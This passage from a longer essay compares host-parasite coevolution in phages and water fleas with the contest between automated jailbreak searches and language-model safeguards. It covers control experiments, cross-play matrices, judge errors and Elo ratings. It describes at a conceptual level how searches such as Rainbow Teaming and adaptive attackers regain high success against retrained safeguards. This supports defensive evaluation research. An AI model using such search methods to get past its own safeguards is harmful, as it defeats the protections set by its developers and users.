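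Buckling and Rainey did this in 2002 with the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. They grew the two together and regularly transferred a sample to fresh nutrients. *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space* summarises the results. Phages from two transfers earlier, or about 14 bacterial generations, infected the bacteria less well than current phages did, and phages from two transfers later infected them better. The trend also held over much longer intervals. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* adds that the bacteria came to resist a wider range of phages and the phages came to infect a wider range of bacteria, as expected in an arms race.

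An experiment with mud from a Belgian pond gave a different result. The mud preserves dormant eggs of the water flea *Daphnia magna* and spores of *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that infects the fleas and stops them reproducing. Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues reported the experiment in *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007). They took two cores of mud up to 39 years old, cut them into layers that each covered two to four years, hatched the eggs and revived the parasites. They then exposed fleas from each layer to parasites from the layer below, the same layer and the layer above.

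On average, parasites from the same layer infected 65% of the fleas, parasites from the past infected 55%, and parasites from the future infected 57%. In an arms race, the future parasites should have done best. They probably did worse because, as the fleas changed, the parasites adapted to the newer types and lost some of their ability to infect the older ones.

Decaestecker and colleagues found that current parasites did better than past ones at 10 of the 13 depths, and better than future ones at 11. This pattern was statistically clear in the core with three parasite samples per layer, but not in the core with only one. An earlier study of the same two species, at another site and over a single year, had found no evidence of co-evolution.

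The parasites' success against fleas of their own time showed no trend over the decades, as expected under Red Queen dynamics. But the parasites produced more and more spores and reduced the fleas' fertility by increasing amounts. So in a single contest, one trait can fluctuate while others move steadily in one direction.

Gandon and colleagues show that the interval between samples also affects which pattern researchers see. Their model of fluctuating selection has two types on each side, whose shares rise and fall in regular waves, with the parasites a little behind the hosts. For samples taken at single moments, the average share of hosts infected is

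½ + *A* × *A*′ × cos(2π(*L* − *D*)/*T*).

Here *D* is the time from the host sample to the parasite sample, *L* is the parasites' lag and *T* is the length of a full cycle. *A* and *A*′ measure how far the shares of a host type and a parasite type swing to either side of one half. Suppose both shares swing between 20% and 80% (so *A* and *A*′ are both 0.3), a cycle lasts 24 generations and the parasites lag by three generations. The table shows what researchers would find if they sampled at three different intervals.

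| Generations between samples | Past parasites | Current parasites | Future parasites | What it looks like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 50% | 56% | 59% | An arms race |
| 12 | 44% | 56% | 44% | Fluctuation |
| 24 | 56% | 56% | 56% | No change at all |

All three rows describe the same contest. A sample often mixes several generations (a layer of the pond's mud may contain 10 to 20), which makes the differences smaller but doesn't change their pattern. To tell escalation from fluctuation, researchers therefore need samples from a long series of rounds, taken at several intervals.

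This should be much easier with language models than with water fleas. A developer can save every version of a safeguard, an attacker can save every archive, and the saved copies don't deteriorate. With these copies, they can build a cross-play matrix, which pairs the attackers from every round with the defenders from every round.

### Why arms races slow down

In *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, Hall and colleagues (2011) analysed evolving populations of the same bacterium and phage that Buckling and Rainey had studied. They found that escalation slowed over time, while fluctuating selection continued and became more important. They used infection tests and tracked changes in a phage gene that probably affects which bacteria the phage can infect.

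Resistance and infectivity levelled off at intermediate values, even though some populations contained bacteria that resisted every phage, or phages that could infect every bacterium. The researchers' explanation is that being a generalist increasingly reduces fitness. Evolution could produce a complete defence, but it apparently reduced the bacteria's fitness too much to take over.

*Phage-driven coevolution reveals trade-off between antibiotic and phage resistance in Salmonella anatum* found a similar change in a different bacterium, with an arms race in transfers 2 to 10 and fluctuation in transfers 12 to 30. But this timing isn't a general rule, since the same paper cites an experiment in which one of three parallel communities showed an arms race and the other two showed fluctuation. The environment also matters. *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*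 (Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues, 2014) found less fluctuation when nutrients were plentiful, and Buckling and Rainey's bacterium and phage fluctuated when they grew in soil. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* reports a similar pattern in nature, where phages on horse chestnut trees infected bacteria from the recent past best and did worse against bacteria from four months earlier.

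Safeguards also make a model less useful as they become more general. A model that refuses every request corresponds to the bacterium that resists every phage. It is less clear that attackers face a similar trade-off. AutoDAN and Rainbow Teaming don't penalise a prompt for working against many safeguards, although a prompt that has to beat all of them may be harder to find. If only defenders face the trade-off, the bacterial experiments may be a poor guide to which pattern of co-evolution will follow.

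### Three conditions

These experiments suggest a test for co-evolution. An attacker A and a defender B co-evolve if

1. A adapts to B,
2. B adapts to A, and
3. the other side's change causes each response.

Time shifts can show that each side has adapted, but not why. Suppose an attacker and a developer never see each other's work, and both switch to a better language model every six months. The attacker's new model writes more effective prompts, and the developer's new model recognises more of them. Late attackers would beat early defenders and late defenders would stop early attackers, as in an arms race, but neither side would have responded to the other.

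To rule this out, researchers need a control in which one side cannot evolve. *Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution* describes such a control for *P. fluorescens* and its phage. Some phages evolved together with their bacteria, while others evolved against bacteria that were kept genetically constant. The phages' genes changed far faster when the bacteria could also evolve, and the genes that changed fastest were those involved in infection. The bacteria's evolution therefore caused much of the phages' evolution.

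An invented example shows how the same control would work for jailbreaks. A search finds prompts that succeed against a model 60% of the time. The developer retrains the model on them, and their success rate drops to 20%. A new search against the retrained model then finds prompts that succeed 55% of the time. If we compare only current opponents, the success rate has gone from 60% to 55%, and little seems to have changed.

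The control for the attacker is a second search that uses the same starting prompts and number of queries but runs against the original model. If the attacker's success rate against the retrained model rises from 20% to 55% after searching again, and the control's prompts succeed against that model 25% of the time, then 5 of the 35 points gained come from the extra searching alone. The other 30 come from searching against the changed safeguard.

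The defender needs a control as well. The developer could retrain another copy of the original model on the same number of the attacker's starting prompts, before the search improved them. If the improved prompts still succeed 50% of the time against this copy, then 10 points of the defender's 40-point gain come from extra safety training in general, and 30 come from adapting to the attacker's improvements.

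Researchers should repeat both the contest and its controls, because two jailbreak contests with identical starting points may end up in very different places. In the phage experiment, populations that started out the same diverged far more from one another when both sides evolved than when the bacteria stayed constant.

The evidence from water fleas satisfies the test less completely than the evidence from bacteria. The pond sediment shows quite directly that the parasites tracked their hosts. Decaestecker and colleagues infer that the fleas changed because of the parasites, and they support this with a simulation and with other studies in which epidemics of the parasite selected for resistant fleas. They couldn't rerun the pond's history without the parasite to check, but an AI developer can rerun almost every part of a contest between jailbreak search and safeguards.

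### Hard cases

A search against a frozen model is not co-evolution, because only the attacker adapts. AutoDAN and Rainbow Teaming search against a fixed target, like the phages that evolved against constant bacteria. Their prompts may improve or even cycle without any change in the defender. Researchers have to check that the whole target is frozen, because a company could update the classifier in front of a model during the search without changing the model's weights.

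The shortest contest that can pass the test for co-evolution is one patch followed by one new search. The attacker's prompts change the defender, and the changed defender then changes which prompts the attacker finds. But the new search may also succeed because the patch blocked only the old prompts. If a control search against the original model finds prompts that work equally well against the patched model, the attacker hasn't responded to the patch. If the control search keeps refining the old prompts, and these fail against the patched model, then the patch caused the attacker to switch, even if the original model already had the weakness it switched to.

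A contest this short can't distinguish an arms race from fluctuation, since the two look the same over a short interval. If the new search doesn't inherit the old archive, its prompts don't descend from the old ones, and a biologist might hesitate to call the process evolution. Such a contest can still pass the test, which requires only adaptation, but a report of the result should mention that the search started without the archive.

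A defender trained on old attacks has adapted to attackers who may no longer exist. If nobody searches for attacks against the new version, only the defender has adapted, and a high score against the old attacks is weak evidence that it will stop the next ones. Gandon and colleagues describe a patient with hepatitis C whose immune system was always behind the virus. Blood plasma from 1990, 13 years after the illness began, could not neutralise the 1977 strain of the virus or the current one. Plasma from a year later neutralised the 1990 strain, but still not the 1977 one. This is only one patient, but a defender trained on recent attacks may likewise fail to stop older ones.

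Outside the laboratory, old attacks usually come from many people, who share prompts and try them on many models. A patch by one company may change how attackers target another company's model. This situation resembles Van Valen's communities more than a host with its parasite. The test still applies to attackers and defenders as groups, but nobody can run the controls, so the third condition is much harder to establish.

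Co-evolution is hardest to test for when a single model plays both attacker and defender. Sharing one set of weights doesn't rule out co-evolution. Males and females of a species share most of their genes, and Gandon and colleagues suggest that time shifts could also help to study co-evolution between the sexes. But training the model to attack changes the same weights that it uses to defend. It might learn to recognise a kind of jailbreak by learning to write it, and its defence would improve without having responded to any attack. To separate the two effects, researchers could train the model only as an attacker, against a frozen copy of itself, and measure how much its defence changes. When the model trains in both roles, only improvement beyond that amount is evidence that the defender is responding to the attacker.

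## Selection targets that the opponent moves

A jailbreak prompt's fitness depends on the safeguard, so we can write it as *f*(*a*, *d*), where *a* is the attack and *d* is the defence. An attack search looks for an *a* that makes *f* large, and its chance of success depends on whether and how *d* changes during the search.

The defence may stay fixed, as it does when AutoDAN or Rainbow Teaming runs against a frozen model. It may change for outside reasons, for instance because the developer wants the model to refuse fewer harmless questions. Or it may change because of the attacks that the search has found. Suppose prompt A succeeds 60% of the time and prompt B 40%. With invented figures, the three possibilities look like this, with one row for each prompt the developer might retrain on:

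| What happens to the safeguard | Success of A afterwards | Success of B afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60% | 40% |
| It changes for outside reasons | 45% | 50% |
| The developer retrains it on A | 5% | 35% |
| The developer retrains it on B | 55% | 5% |

The outside change hurts A, but it would have happened whichever prompt the search had found. Retraining most hurts the prompt that the search found, so only in this case does finding a successful prompt make that prompt less effective. In symbols, *d*ₜ₊₁ = *R*(*d*ₜ, *A*ₜ), where *A*ₜ is the set of attacks found in round *t* and *R* is how the developer responds to them.

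Machine-learning researchers call a change endogenous if a deployed model causes it and exogenous if it comes from outside. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts which patients will be readmitted. The population ages regardless of the predictions, which is an exogenous change. A high-risk prediction may also lead doctors to treat a patient early, so that the patient stays well, which is an endogenous change. Real safeguards usually change for both reasons at once.

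### Coupled fitness landscapes

Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape. Each possible organism is a place on the map, its neighbours are the organisms that differ from it by one mutation, and its height is its fitness. The 19-point rucksack stood on a minor peak, because every single change led downhill. Kauffman and Johnsen (1991), in *Coevolution to the Edge of Chaos*, studied what happens when one species' adaptation reshapes another's landscape. In their example, a frog develops a sticky tongue, and the fly should now develop slippery feet. The fly's fitness might be:

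| | Frogs with ordinary tongues | Frogs with sticky tongues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fly with ordinary feet | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Fly with slippery feet | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Slippery feet lower the fly's fitness from 0.8 to 0.6 against ordinary tongues, but raise it from 0.2 to 0.5 against sticky ones. The change in tongues therefore moves the fly's fitness peak, even though the fly hasn't changed.

In the full model, each species has *N* traits that are either present or absent. Each trait makes a contribution *w* to fitness, a random number between 0 and 1, and the species' fitness is the average:

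*F* = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*_*N*) / *N*.

A trait's contribution depends on the trait itself, on *K* other traits of the same species, and on *C* traits of each species it interacts with. *K* controls how rugged the landscape is. If *K* is zero, the landscape has a single peak that a species can climb from anywhere. If every trait depends on every other, a species with 24 traits has roughly 670,000 peaks, most of them mediocre. *C* controls the strength of the coupling, which is how much one species' landscape changes when another species moves.

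The species take turns trying one random mutation, and each keeps its mutation if its own fitness rises. The process stops if the species reach a state where none of them can improve by a single mutation while the others stay the same. This is a local version of a Nash equilibrium.

Two species soon stopped changing when *K* was larger than *C*, but roughly once *C* exceeded *K*, they took very long to settle, and stronger coupling lowered the fitness of both in the meantime. Adding species had a similar effect. With 24 traits, *K* = 10 and *C* = 2, a group of four settled within 2,000 generations, but groups of eight and sixteen were still changing after 8,000. The sixteen species stayed barely above a fitness of 0.5, the average without any selection, even though every move had improved the species that made it. In later simulations reported in *On Sexual Selection* (2021), coupling also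 lowered fitness significantly. This happened once *C* reached *K* with 20 traits, and at every level of ruggedness with 100 traits.

*Models of Extinction* explains why ruggedness helps a system settle. On a rugged landscape there is always a peak nearby, so a species changes only a few traits before it stops and hardly disturbs its neighbours. On a smooth landscape it climbs further and changes more of the traits that other species depend on. According to *Introduction to the statistical theory of Darwinian evolution*, the system can't come to rest if one species' adaptation forces more than one other species, on average, to adapt in turn, just as an epidemic keeps spreading when each patient infects more than one other person.

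Kauffman and Johnsen also suspected that natural selection would tune ecosystems to the boundary between rest and endless change, where average fitness was highest. *Mass Extinctions vs. Uniformitarianism in Biological Evolution* cites later proofs that their model does not move to this boundary by itself.

In a jailbreak contest, a filter that blocks one phrase changes the fitness of few prompts, which resembles weak coupling. Retraining the whole model can change the fitness of all of them. If the analogy holds, contests with narrow patches should settle sooner, though they may settle where the attacker's prompts still work well. In Kauffman and Johnsen's simulations, a species that could change many traits at once was less likely to settle, because it had fewer states that no mutation could improve. Attack searches that use a language model to mutate prompts can also change many features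 at once.

But the model probably overstates how easily an arms race comes to rest, because it draws the effects between species at random. One species' adaptation may help the other, whereas attackers and defenders mostly want opposite things. If each side has ten options with random payoffs, and the two sides' payoffs are unrelated, there is about a 67% chance that at least one pair of choices is an equilibrium. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the chance is about one in 9,000, because the attacker's payoff has to be both the highest across the attacker's ten options and the lowest across the defender's ten. Defenders also care about over-refusal, so the two sides' interests aren't completely opposed and the true chance lies somewhere in between.

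### When retraining settles

A separate line of theory covers the loop from the retrainer's side. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Fraud detection is another example in the paper, since fraudsters adapt to the detector.

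Let *θ* be the settings of a model, and let *D*(*θ*) be the data that the world produces once that model is in use. For a safeguard, these data include the prompts that attackers send. Retraining then works as follows:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* with the lowest average loss on data from *D*(*θ*ₜ).

The loss is a measure of the model's errors. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has brought about gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

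*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Here *ε* is the sensitivity of the data, the most they can shift per unit of change in the model. *γ* is the minimum curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best settings. *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. Each round multiplies the model's distance from the stable point by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so a ratio of 0.5 at least halves the distance each round.

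Suppose a safeguard has a single setting *θ* and the attacks sit at *z* = 1 − *εθ*, so attackers back away as the setting rises. The developer always moves the setting to where the attacks were last seen. With the loss ½(*z* − *θ*)², *γ* and *β* both equal 1, so the limit on *ε* is 1 and retraining should settle if *ε* is below it.

| *ε* | The setting in successive rounds |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63, … and finally 0.67 |
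| 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … |
| 1.5 | 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.63, … |

Perdomo and colleagues used 18,357 credit records to simulate loan applicants who could adjust three of their ten features to look more creditworthy. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants changed little and failed to settle when they changed a lot. However, the theoretical limits can be too strict. Adjusting the model in small steps instead of retraining it fully still settled for small values of *ε*, although none of the values tested met the condition for that method.

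### Attackers who jump

Modern safeguards don't meet the theorem's requirement on the loss, because a neural network's loss has many local minima. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) may offer a way around this. It proves convergence without the curvature requirement, under a slightly different assumption about how the data change in response to the model.

The attackers' response is a bigger problem, because the theorem requires small changes in the model to cause only small changes in the data. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 while the setting is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists.

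An attacker who always uses the best available prompt may switch prompts after a very small patch. If prompt A succeeds 50% of the time and prompt B 49%, a patch that takes two points off A makes every such attacker switch to B. If the two success rates were closer, an even smaller patch would have the same effect, so no finite *ε* describes the response. If attackers instead chose the two prompts in proportion to their success, A's share would fall only from 50.5% to 49.5%. How attackers choose prompts therefore affects whether the defender's retraining can settle. People who share jailbreaks tend to copy whatever currently works best, so real attackers probably don't meet the condition that *ε* be finite. Convergence is then no longer guaranteed, though the contest won't necessarily cycle.

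With an archive, the data may shift less from round to round than with a search that reports only its winner. Rainbow Teaming would report both A and B, so the developer could train on both before anyone switched from one to the other.

Developers can also train on older data along with the latest. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) includes a close variant of the alternating example that uses all the data seen so far for each retraining. Starting from 0, the settings are then 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching one half. For a safeguard, this would mean keeping every old attack in the training set.

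A much more general proof allows the data to respond in any way, including abruptly. If the developer's learning algorithm does about as well over time as the best single model chosen in hindsight, then a random mixture of all the models it has produced is stable, meaning that no single model would do better on the data that results from using the mixture. Such algorithms exist for convex losses, where every local minimum is a global one, but neural network losses are generally not convex, so the result gives little assurance about them. A random mixture is also an awkward safeguard, because an attacker could resend the same prompt until one of the weak early versions answered it.

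Mixing in data that don't respond to the model makes the original condition easier to meet. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, let a share *α* of the data come from outside the loop, and the condition becomes

*ε* < *γ* / ((1 − *α*)*β*).

If half the training prompts come from a fixed collection, the rest can be twice as sensitive, but the newest attacks carry less weight. If the outside data keep changing, the stable point also moves, and the retrained model lags behind it.

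More players make stability harder to guarantee, much as more species did in the coupled landscapes. Farina and Perdomo describe an earlier condition for several developers who all influence the same data. It requires the square root of the sum of the developers' squared *εβ*/*γ* ratios to stay below 1. If each developer's ratio is 0.4, the condition guarantees stability for six developers but not for seven.

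A stable safeguard can also be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model is the one with the highest loss when each model is measured on the data it brings about. A contest between attackers and safeguards could likewise settle at a high attack success rate. The developer would see no reason to retrain, because no other model would do better against the current attacks.

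### One retraining and a second search

Samvelyan and colleagues took one model through a single cycle of this loop. They ran Rainbow Teaming 15 times against the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, producing 15 archives with 1,500 prompts in total. They used 12 archives (1,200 prompts) for training and three (300 prompts) for testing. A larger Llama 2 model, with a system prompt written for the purpose, generated safe refusals to the training prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the smaller model on these pairs.

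The success rate of the 300 test prompts fell from 92% to 0.3% (about one prompt) as judged by GPT-4, and from 95% to 0.7% as judged by Llama Guard. The researchers then ran a new search against the fine-tuned model, and after 2,000 iterations 39% of the search's prompts succeeded.

| Prompts from a search against | Success on the original model | Success on the fine-tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
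| The original model | 92% | 0.3% |
| The fine-tuned model | Not reported | 39% |

The 92% measures attacks against the model they evolved on. The 0.3% measures how often attacks of the kind that worked on that model still succeed after fine-tuning. The test prompts were new to the fine-tuned model, but they came from the same search method, run against the original model, with the same categories and styles. The 39% is the best estimate of the safeguard's strength against someone who searches again, and a developer who stopped testing at the 0.3% would have wrongly thought the problem almost solved.

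The test archives also serve as a control for the attacker, though apparently not by design. They came from separate searches against the original model, and their prompts almost never worked on the fine-tuned one. More searching against the original model would therefore have achieved very little, so nearly all of the 39% must come from searching against the changed safeguard.

The defender's side of the experiment has no such control, so fine-tuning on ordinary harmful requests, which no search had improved, might have given part of the same protection. Some of the protection was general, since the success rate of PAIR, the rival search method, fell from 14% to zero on a separate list of requests. The table also omits the new prompts' success rate on the original model. If they worked there too, the second search probably found attacks that were strong in general, and if they failed, it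 found weaknesses specific to the fine-tuned version.

Fine-tuning made the attacker's task harder, since the same method ended at 39% instead of 92%. The model's other measured scores fell only slightly. Accuracy went from 22.4% to 21.9% on school mathematics problems and from 41.2% to 40.5% on a broad knowledge test, and an automatic helpfulness score went from 0.518 to 0.513. None of these measures counts refusals of harmless requests, which one would expect to increase after training only on refusals.

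The experiment covered one small model from 2023 and only one cycle. The 39% also depends on the search budget, and a longer search might have produced a higher figure. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds to make the model more robust but didn't run them, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the figure would have kept falling, levelled off or risen again.

The same gap between old attacks and new ones appears in other systems. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences with adaptive attackers, who search anew against each defence. The attackers exceeded 90% success against most of the defences, although the rates first reported for most of them were near zero.

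### When the judge is the weak point

In a search, fitness is always measured through the verdict of a judge, which applies some policy about what the model may say. The measured fitness is therefore *F*(*a*, *d*, *j*, *p*) rather than *f*(*a*, *d*), where *j* is the judge and *p* is the policy. A change in either can move the selection target even if the attack and the safeguard stay the same.

Suppose a search has collected 200 answers, and the judge counts 60 of them as violations, a success rate of 30%. The developer then tightens the policy, and 20 previously acceptable answers become violations. The success rate rises to 40%, although nobody has written a better prompt. Policies often change for outside reasons, such as a new law, but a developer may also tighten one in response to attacks, which makes the policy part of the arms race.

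A search also selects for the wrong thing when its judge makes mistakes. Samvelyan and colleagues ran Rainbow Teaming on requests for help with cyberattacks and insecure code. An automatic scorer of the same kind that had guided the search marked every prompt in the final archives as a success against all four target models. Human experts put the success rates at 80% for two of the models and at 92% and 94% for the others. The experts therefore rejected 6% to 20% of the prompts that the scorer had accepted, depending on the model.

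As a safeguard improves, a larger share of the prompts flagged as successes are false positives. Suppose a search tries 1,000 prompts and 10 of them work. The judge flags all 10, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the 990 failures, or about 10 more. Half of the flagged prompts are then false positives, even though the judge classified 99% of all the prompts correctly. If the developer improves the safeguard so that only one prompt in 1,000 works, the judge still wrongly flags about 10 failures, and about 91% of the flagged prompts are false positives. Selection makes this worse because the search produces variants of the prompts that were wrongly flagged. An attacker may therefore seem to be keeping up with a better safeguard when it is mostly getting better at triggering the judge's errors.

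If the developer fine-tunes the model to refuse every prompt in the archive, the error carries over to the model, which learns to refuse prompts whose answers were harmless. This over-refusal may lower the success rate of the next search, which looks like progress.

Developers can correct the judge, but if they retrain it on its mistakes after every round, it changes along with the attacks and safeguards, and its scores are no longer comparable over time. A judge that runs on a company's hosted model may also change without notice. It is safer to keep one frozen judge for all rounds and have people check a sample of the successes from each. When a better judge becomes available, researchers can use it to rescore every saved answer from earlier rounds, and the difference between the old and new scores shows how much of the change is due to the judge alone.

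## Telling progress from mere change

Even when one frozen judge scores every round, the success rate between current opponents reveals little about whether either side has improved. Suppose attackers succeed 50% of the time in each of three rounds. Perhaps neither side has changed, both have improved equally, or both have gone in circles, with attackers returning to old prompts that the latest safeguard no longer stops. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call graphs of such scores over time "effectively meaningless" because the opponent changes from one point to the next.

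### Two cross-play matrices

A cross-play matrix can distinguish these three histories. In the two invented examples below, rows are attackers, columns are defenders, and each cell is the attack success rate.

| Steady progress | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker 1 | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Attacker 2 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Attacker 3 | 95% | 80% | 50% |

Attacker 3, in the bottom row, succeeds 50% of the time against the defender from its own round, 80% against the previous defender and 95% against the oldest. Attacker 1 succeeds 50% of the time against the defender from its own round, but only 5% against defender 3. The attackers get stronger down every column, and the defenders get stronger along every row. The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows attackers and defenders from the same round, and the success rate there stays at 50% because both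 sides improve at the same pace.

| Cycle | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker 1 | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Attacker 2 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Attacker 3 | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The diagonal and the cells next to it are the same here. Each attacker still beats the previous round's defender 80% of the time, and each defender still holds the previous round's attacker to 20%. Only the two far corners differ. Attacker 3 succeeds 20% of the time against defender 1, so it has lost what made attacker 2 effective against that defender. Attacker 1, though two rounds out of date, succeeds 80% of the time against defender 3. Defender 1 is the best available defense against attacker 3, so round 4 may look much like round 1.

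If neither side had changed, all nine cells would contain 50%. A researcher who tested only neighbouring rounds would see the same arms race in both tables. Time-shift experiments in biology need several intervals for the same reason.

### Testing against ancestors

Cliff and Miller introduced this kind of test to evolutionary computing in 1995, while evolving simulated pursuers and evaders. After each run, they tested the best individual of every generation against the best opponents of its own and all earlier generations. They called the method "current individual versus ancestral opponents", or CIAO. For attackers, it fills in the diagonal of the matrix and everything to the left of it. Attacker 3's results, from the current defender back to the earliest, are 50%, 80% and 95% under steady progress, but 50%, 80% and 20% in the cycle. Over a long run, steady progress should produce a smooth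 gradient and a regular cycle should produce diagonal bands.

Real plots are messier. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 in the literature, none of which had regular bands. Eight showed progress, four showed no progress and ten were an irregular patchwork.

Cartlidge and Bullock evolved players of rock-paper-scissors to find out what a patchwork means. When a player's genes were its probabilities of choosing each move, the two populations cycled about every 40 generations and the plot had the expected bands. When the players were small programs that reacted to the opponent's moves, the populations cycled irregularly and the plot was a patchwork. But the plot was also a patchwork when players reproduced at random, without selection. Cartlidge and Bullock could tell cycling from random drift only by looking at the moves. In the cycling populations, but not the drifting ones, whenever one side's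 best player came to favour rock, the other side's best player came to favour paper.

Researchers could do the same with jailbreaks by recording which kinds of attack dominate each round and checking whether the same changes in the safeguard bring back the same sequence of attacks. A language model that keeps writing the same few prompts might also return to old attacks, but it wouldn't do so in response to changes in the safeguard.

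Beating every ancestor also doesn't guarantee success against future opponents. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish local progress (against current competitors), historical progress (against past ones) and global progress (against new ones). They report that earlier competitive co-evolution experiments had shown no evidence of long-term global progress. This is compatible with the eight plots that showed progress, since a CIAO plot can detect only historical progress.

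In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon give an example of the difference. They evolved virtual creatures that competed for possession of a cube. In one run, several champions beat every opponent sampled from that run. When these champions faced champions from other runs, some beat nearly all of them, while others did much worse. Miconi and Channon also describe an earlier experiment by Nolfi and Floreano, who evolved one group of robots against all previous champions and another against only the latest. The first group beat their own ancestors more reliably, but in some circumstances they lost to the second.

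Computation is another limit, because the matrix grows with the square of the number of rounds. Three rounds need nine pairings, and 100 rounds need 10,000. At 100 attempts per pairing, 10,000 pairings require a million answers from the target and a million verdicts from the judge. Miconi and Channon tested only every tenth generation, which reduced 250,000 pairings to 2,500, and they argue that this loses only short-term detail. For jailbreaks that detail may be important, since a cycle that repeats every ten rounds would look like no change. Testing every tenth round and also one unbroken block of rounds would be safer.

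Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, computed a cross-play matrix for language models. The attackers hid known types of weakness in changes to a program, inside isolated test systems, and the defenders reviewed the changes. Over 1,000 rounds, the attackers evaded the current defenders about 14% of the time, with no significant trend. But their evasion rate against the original defenders rose from 19% to 37%, and the defenders' accuracy against the original attackers rose from 62% to 89%. Both sides therefore improved even though the evasion rate between current opponents stayed flat, and the matrix resembles the steady-progress example more than the cycle.

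It is also noisy. Each cell is based on 120 attempts, so its margin of error is 4 to 9 percentage points. One possible sign of a cycle is a pair of defenders that each do better than the other against some attacker. Pahwa and colleagues decided not to report the number of such pairs, because noise alone would make about 14 of their 15 pairs look that way. A reversal as large as the one between 20% and 80% in the invented cycle would stand out from this noise, but a five-point reversal would not.

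### Opponents from outside the contest

The usual remedy for unrepresentative ancestors is to test against held-out opponents, which neither side faced during training. Miconi and Channon take theirs from other runs of the same experiment. A developer could likewise run a jailbreak contest twice from different random starting points and test the attackers from one run against the defenders from the other. But both runs would use the same mutator, judge and original model, so they could share blind spots. An attack method used in neither run would be a harder test.

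Progress can shrink by more than half outside the contest. Pahwa and colleagues' defenders started from a model that already had ordinary security training. Co-evolution raised its accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0% on the application used in the contest, but only from 59.3% to 64.8% on four unfamiliar applications, where guessing would score 50%.

If a developer repeatedly uses a fixed set of held-out prompts to choose between versions of a safeguard, the chosen versions will gradually come to fit those prompts. The prompts also can't adapt. Retraining Llama 2 stopped nearly all the prompts from the old search but far fewer from a new one. It is therefore better to hold out a search method than a list of prompts, and to run it afresh against every saved version of the safeguard with the same number of queries. To measure the attackers, the developer can test each round's prompts on a few frozen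 safeguards that no search in the contest has used.

### Elo ratings and their failure

Nobody can easily take in a matrix with thousands of cells. The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, reduces it to one number per player. If an attacker has the rating *a* and a defender has the rating *d*, the predicted attack success rate is

1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *a*)/400)).

An attacker and defender with equal ratings each have a predicted 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 241 points raises the leader's predicted chance to 80%. After each match, both ratings change in proportion to the difference between the result and the prediction. With the commonly used step of 32 points, an attacker that wins when its predicted chance was 20% gains 32 × (1 − 0.2), or about 26 points, and the defender loses the same number.

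This rating system fits the steady-progress matrix well. If the three attackers are rated 0, 241 and 482, and the three defenders have the same ratings, the formula gives the right value for every cell except the far corners, where it predicts 94% and 6% instead of 95% and 5%.

In the cycle, all six players get the same rating, so the formula predicts 50% everywhere and is off by 30 points in six of the nine cells. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) explains that Elo ratings settle when each player's predicted total matches its actual total, so they depend only on the totals. Every row and column of the cycle averages 50%, as it would if neither side had ever changed. Rock, paper and scissors get equal ratings for the same reason, although paper always beats rock.

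Cycles also occur in practice. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at three Go programs, two of them versions of AlphaGo. The version with a value network beat the version with a policy network 70% of the time, the policy version always beat the third program, Zen, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Their extended system, which gives each player extra numbers to describe cyclic relations, predicted the right favourite in all three.

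*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) is less pessimistic. It finds that even in games where cycles occur, for many players A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, which is why so many sports can use Elo. Elo may suit jailbreaks less well. In the transfer tests described earlier, prompts bred against Llama 2 did far better on Llama 2 than prompts bred against Llama 3, and far worse on Llama 3. Like a cycle, this reversal breaks the assumption that a higher-rated attacker does better against every defender, so no single rating per attacker can represent both results.

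Duplicate players also distort the ratings. Suppose someone enters attacker 3 from the cycle nine times under different names. Defender 1 now stops 72% of attacks on average and defender 2 only 28%, so defender 1 gets a much higher rating although neither has changed. The copies needn't be exact. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) counts players that perform alike as clones and finds that Elo's prediction errors can grow very quickly as clones are added. Jailbreak archives are especially prone to this problem because slight variants of one successful prompt can fill many cells.

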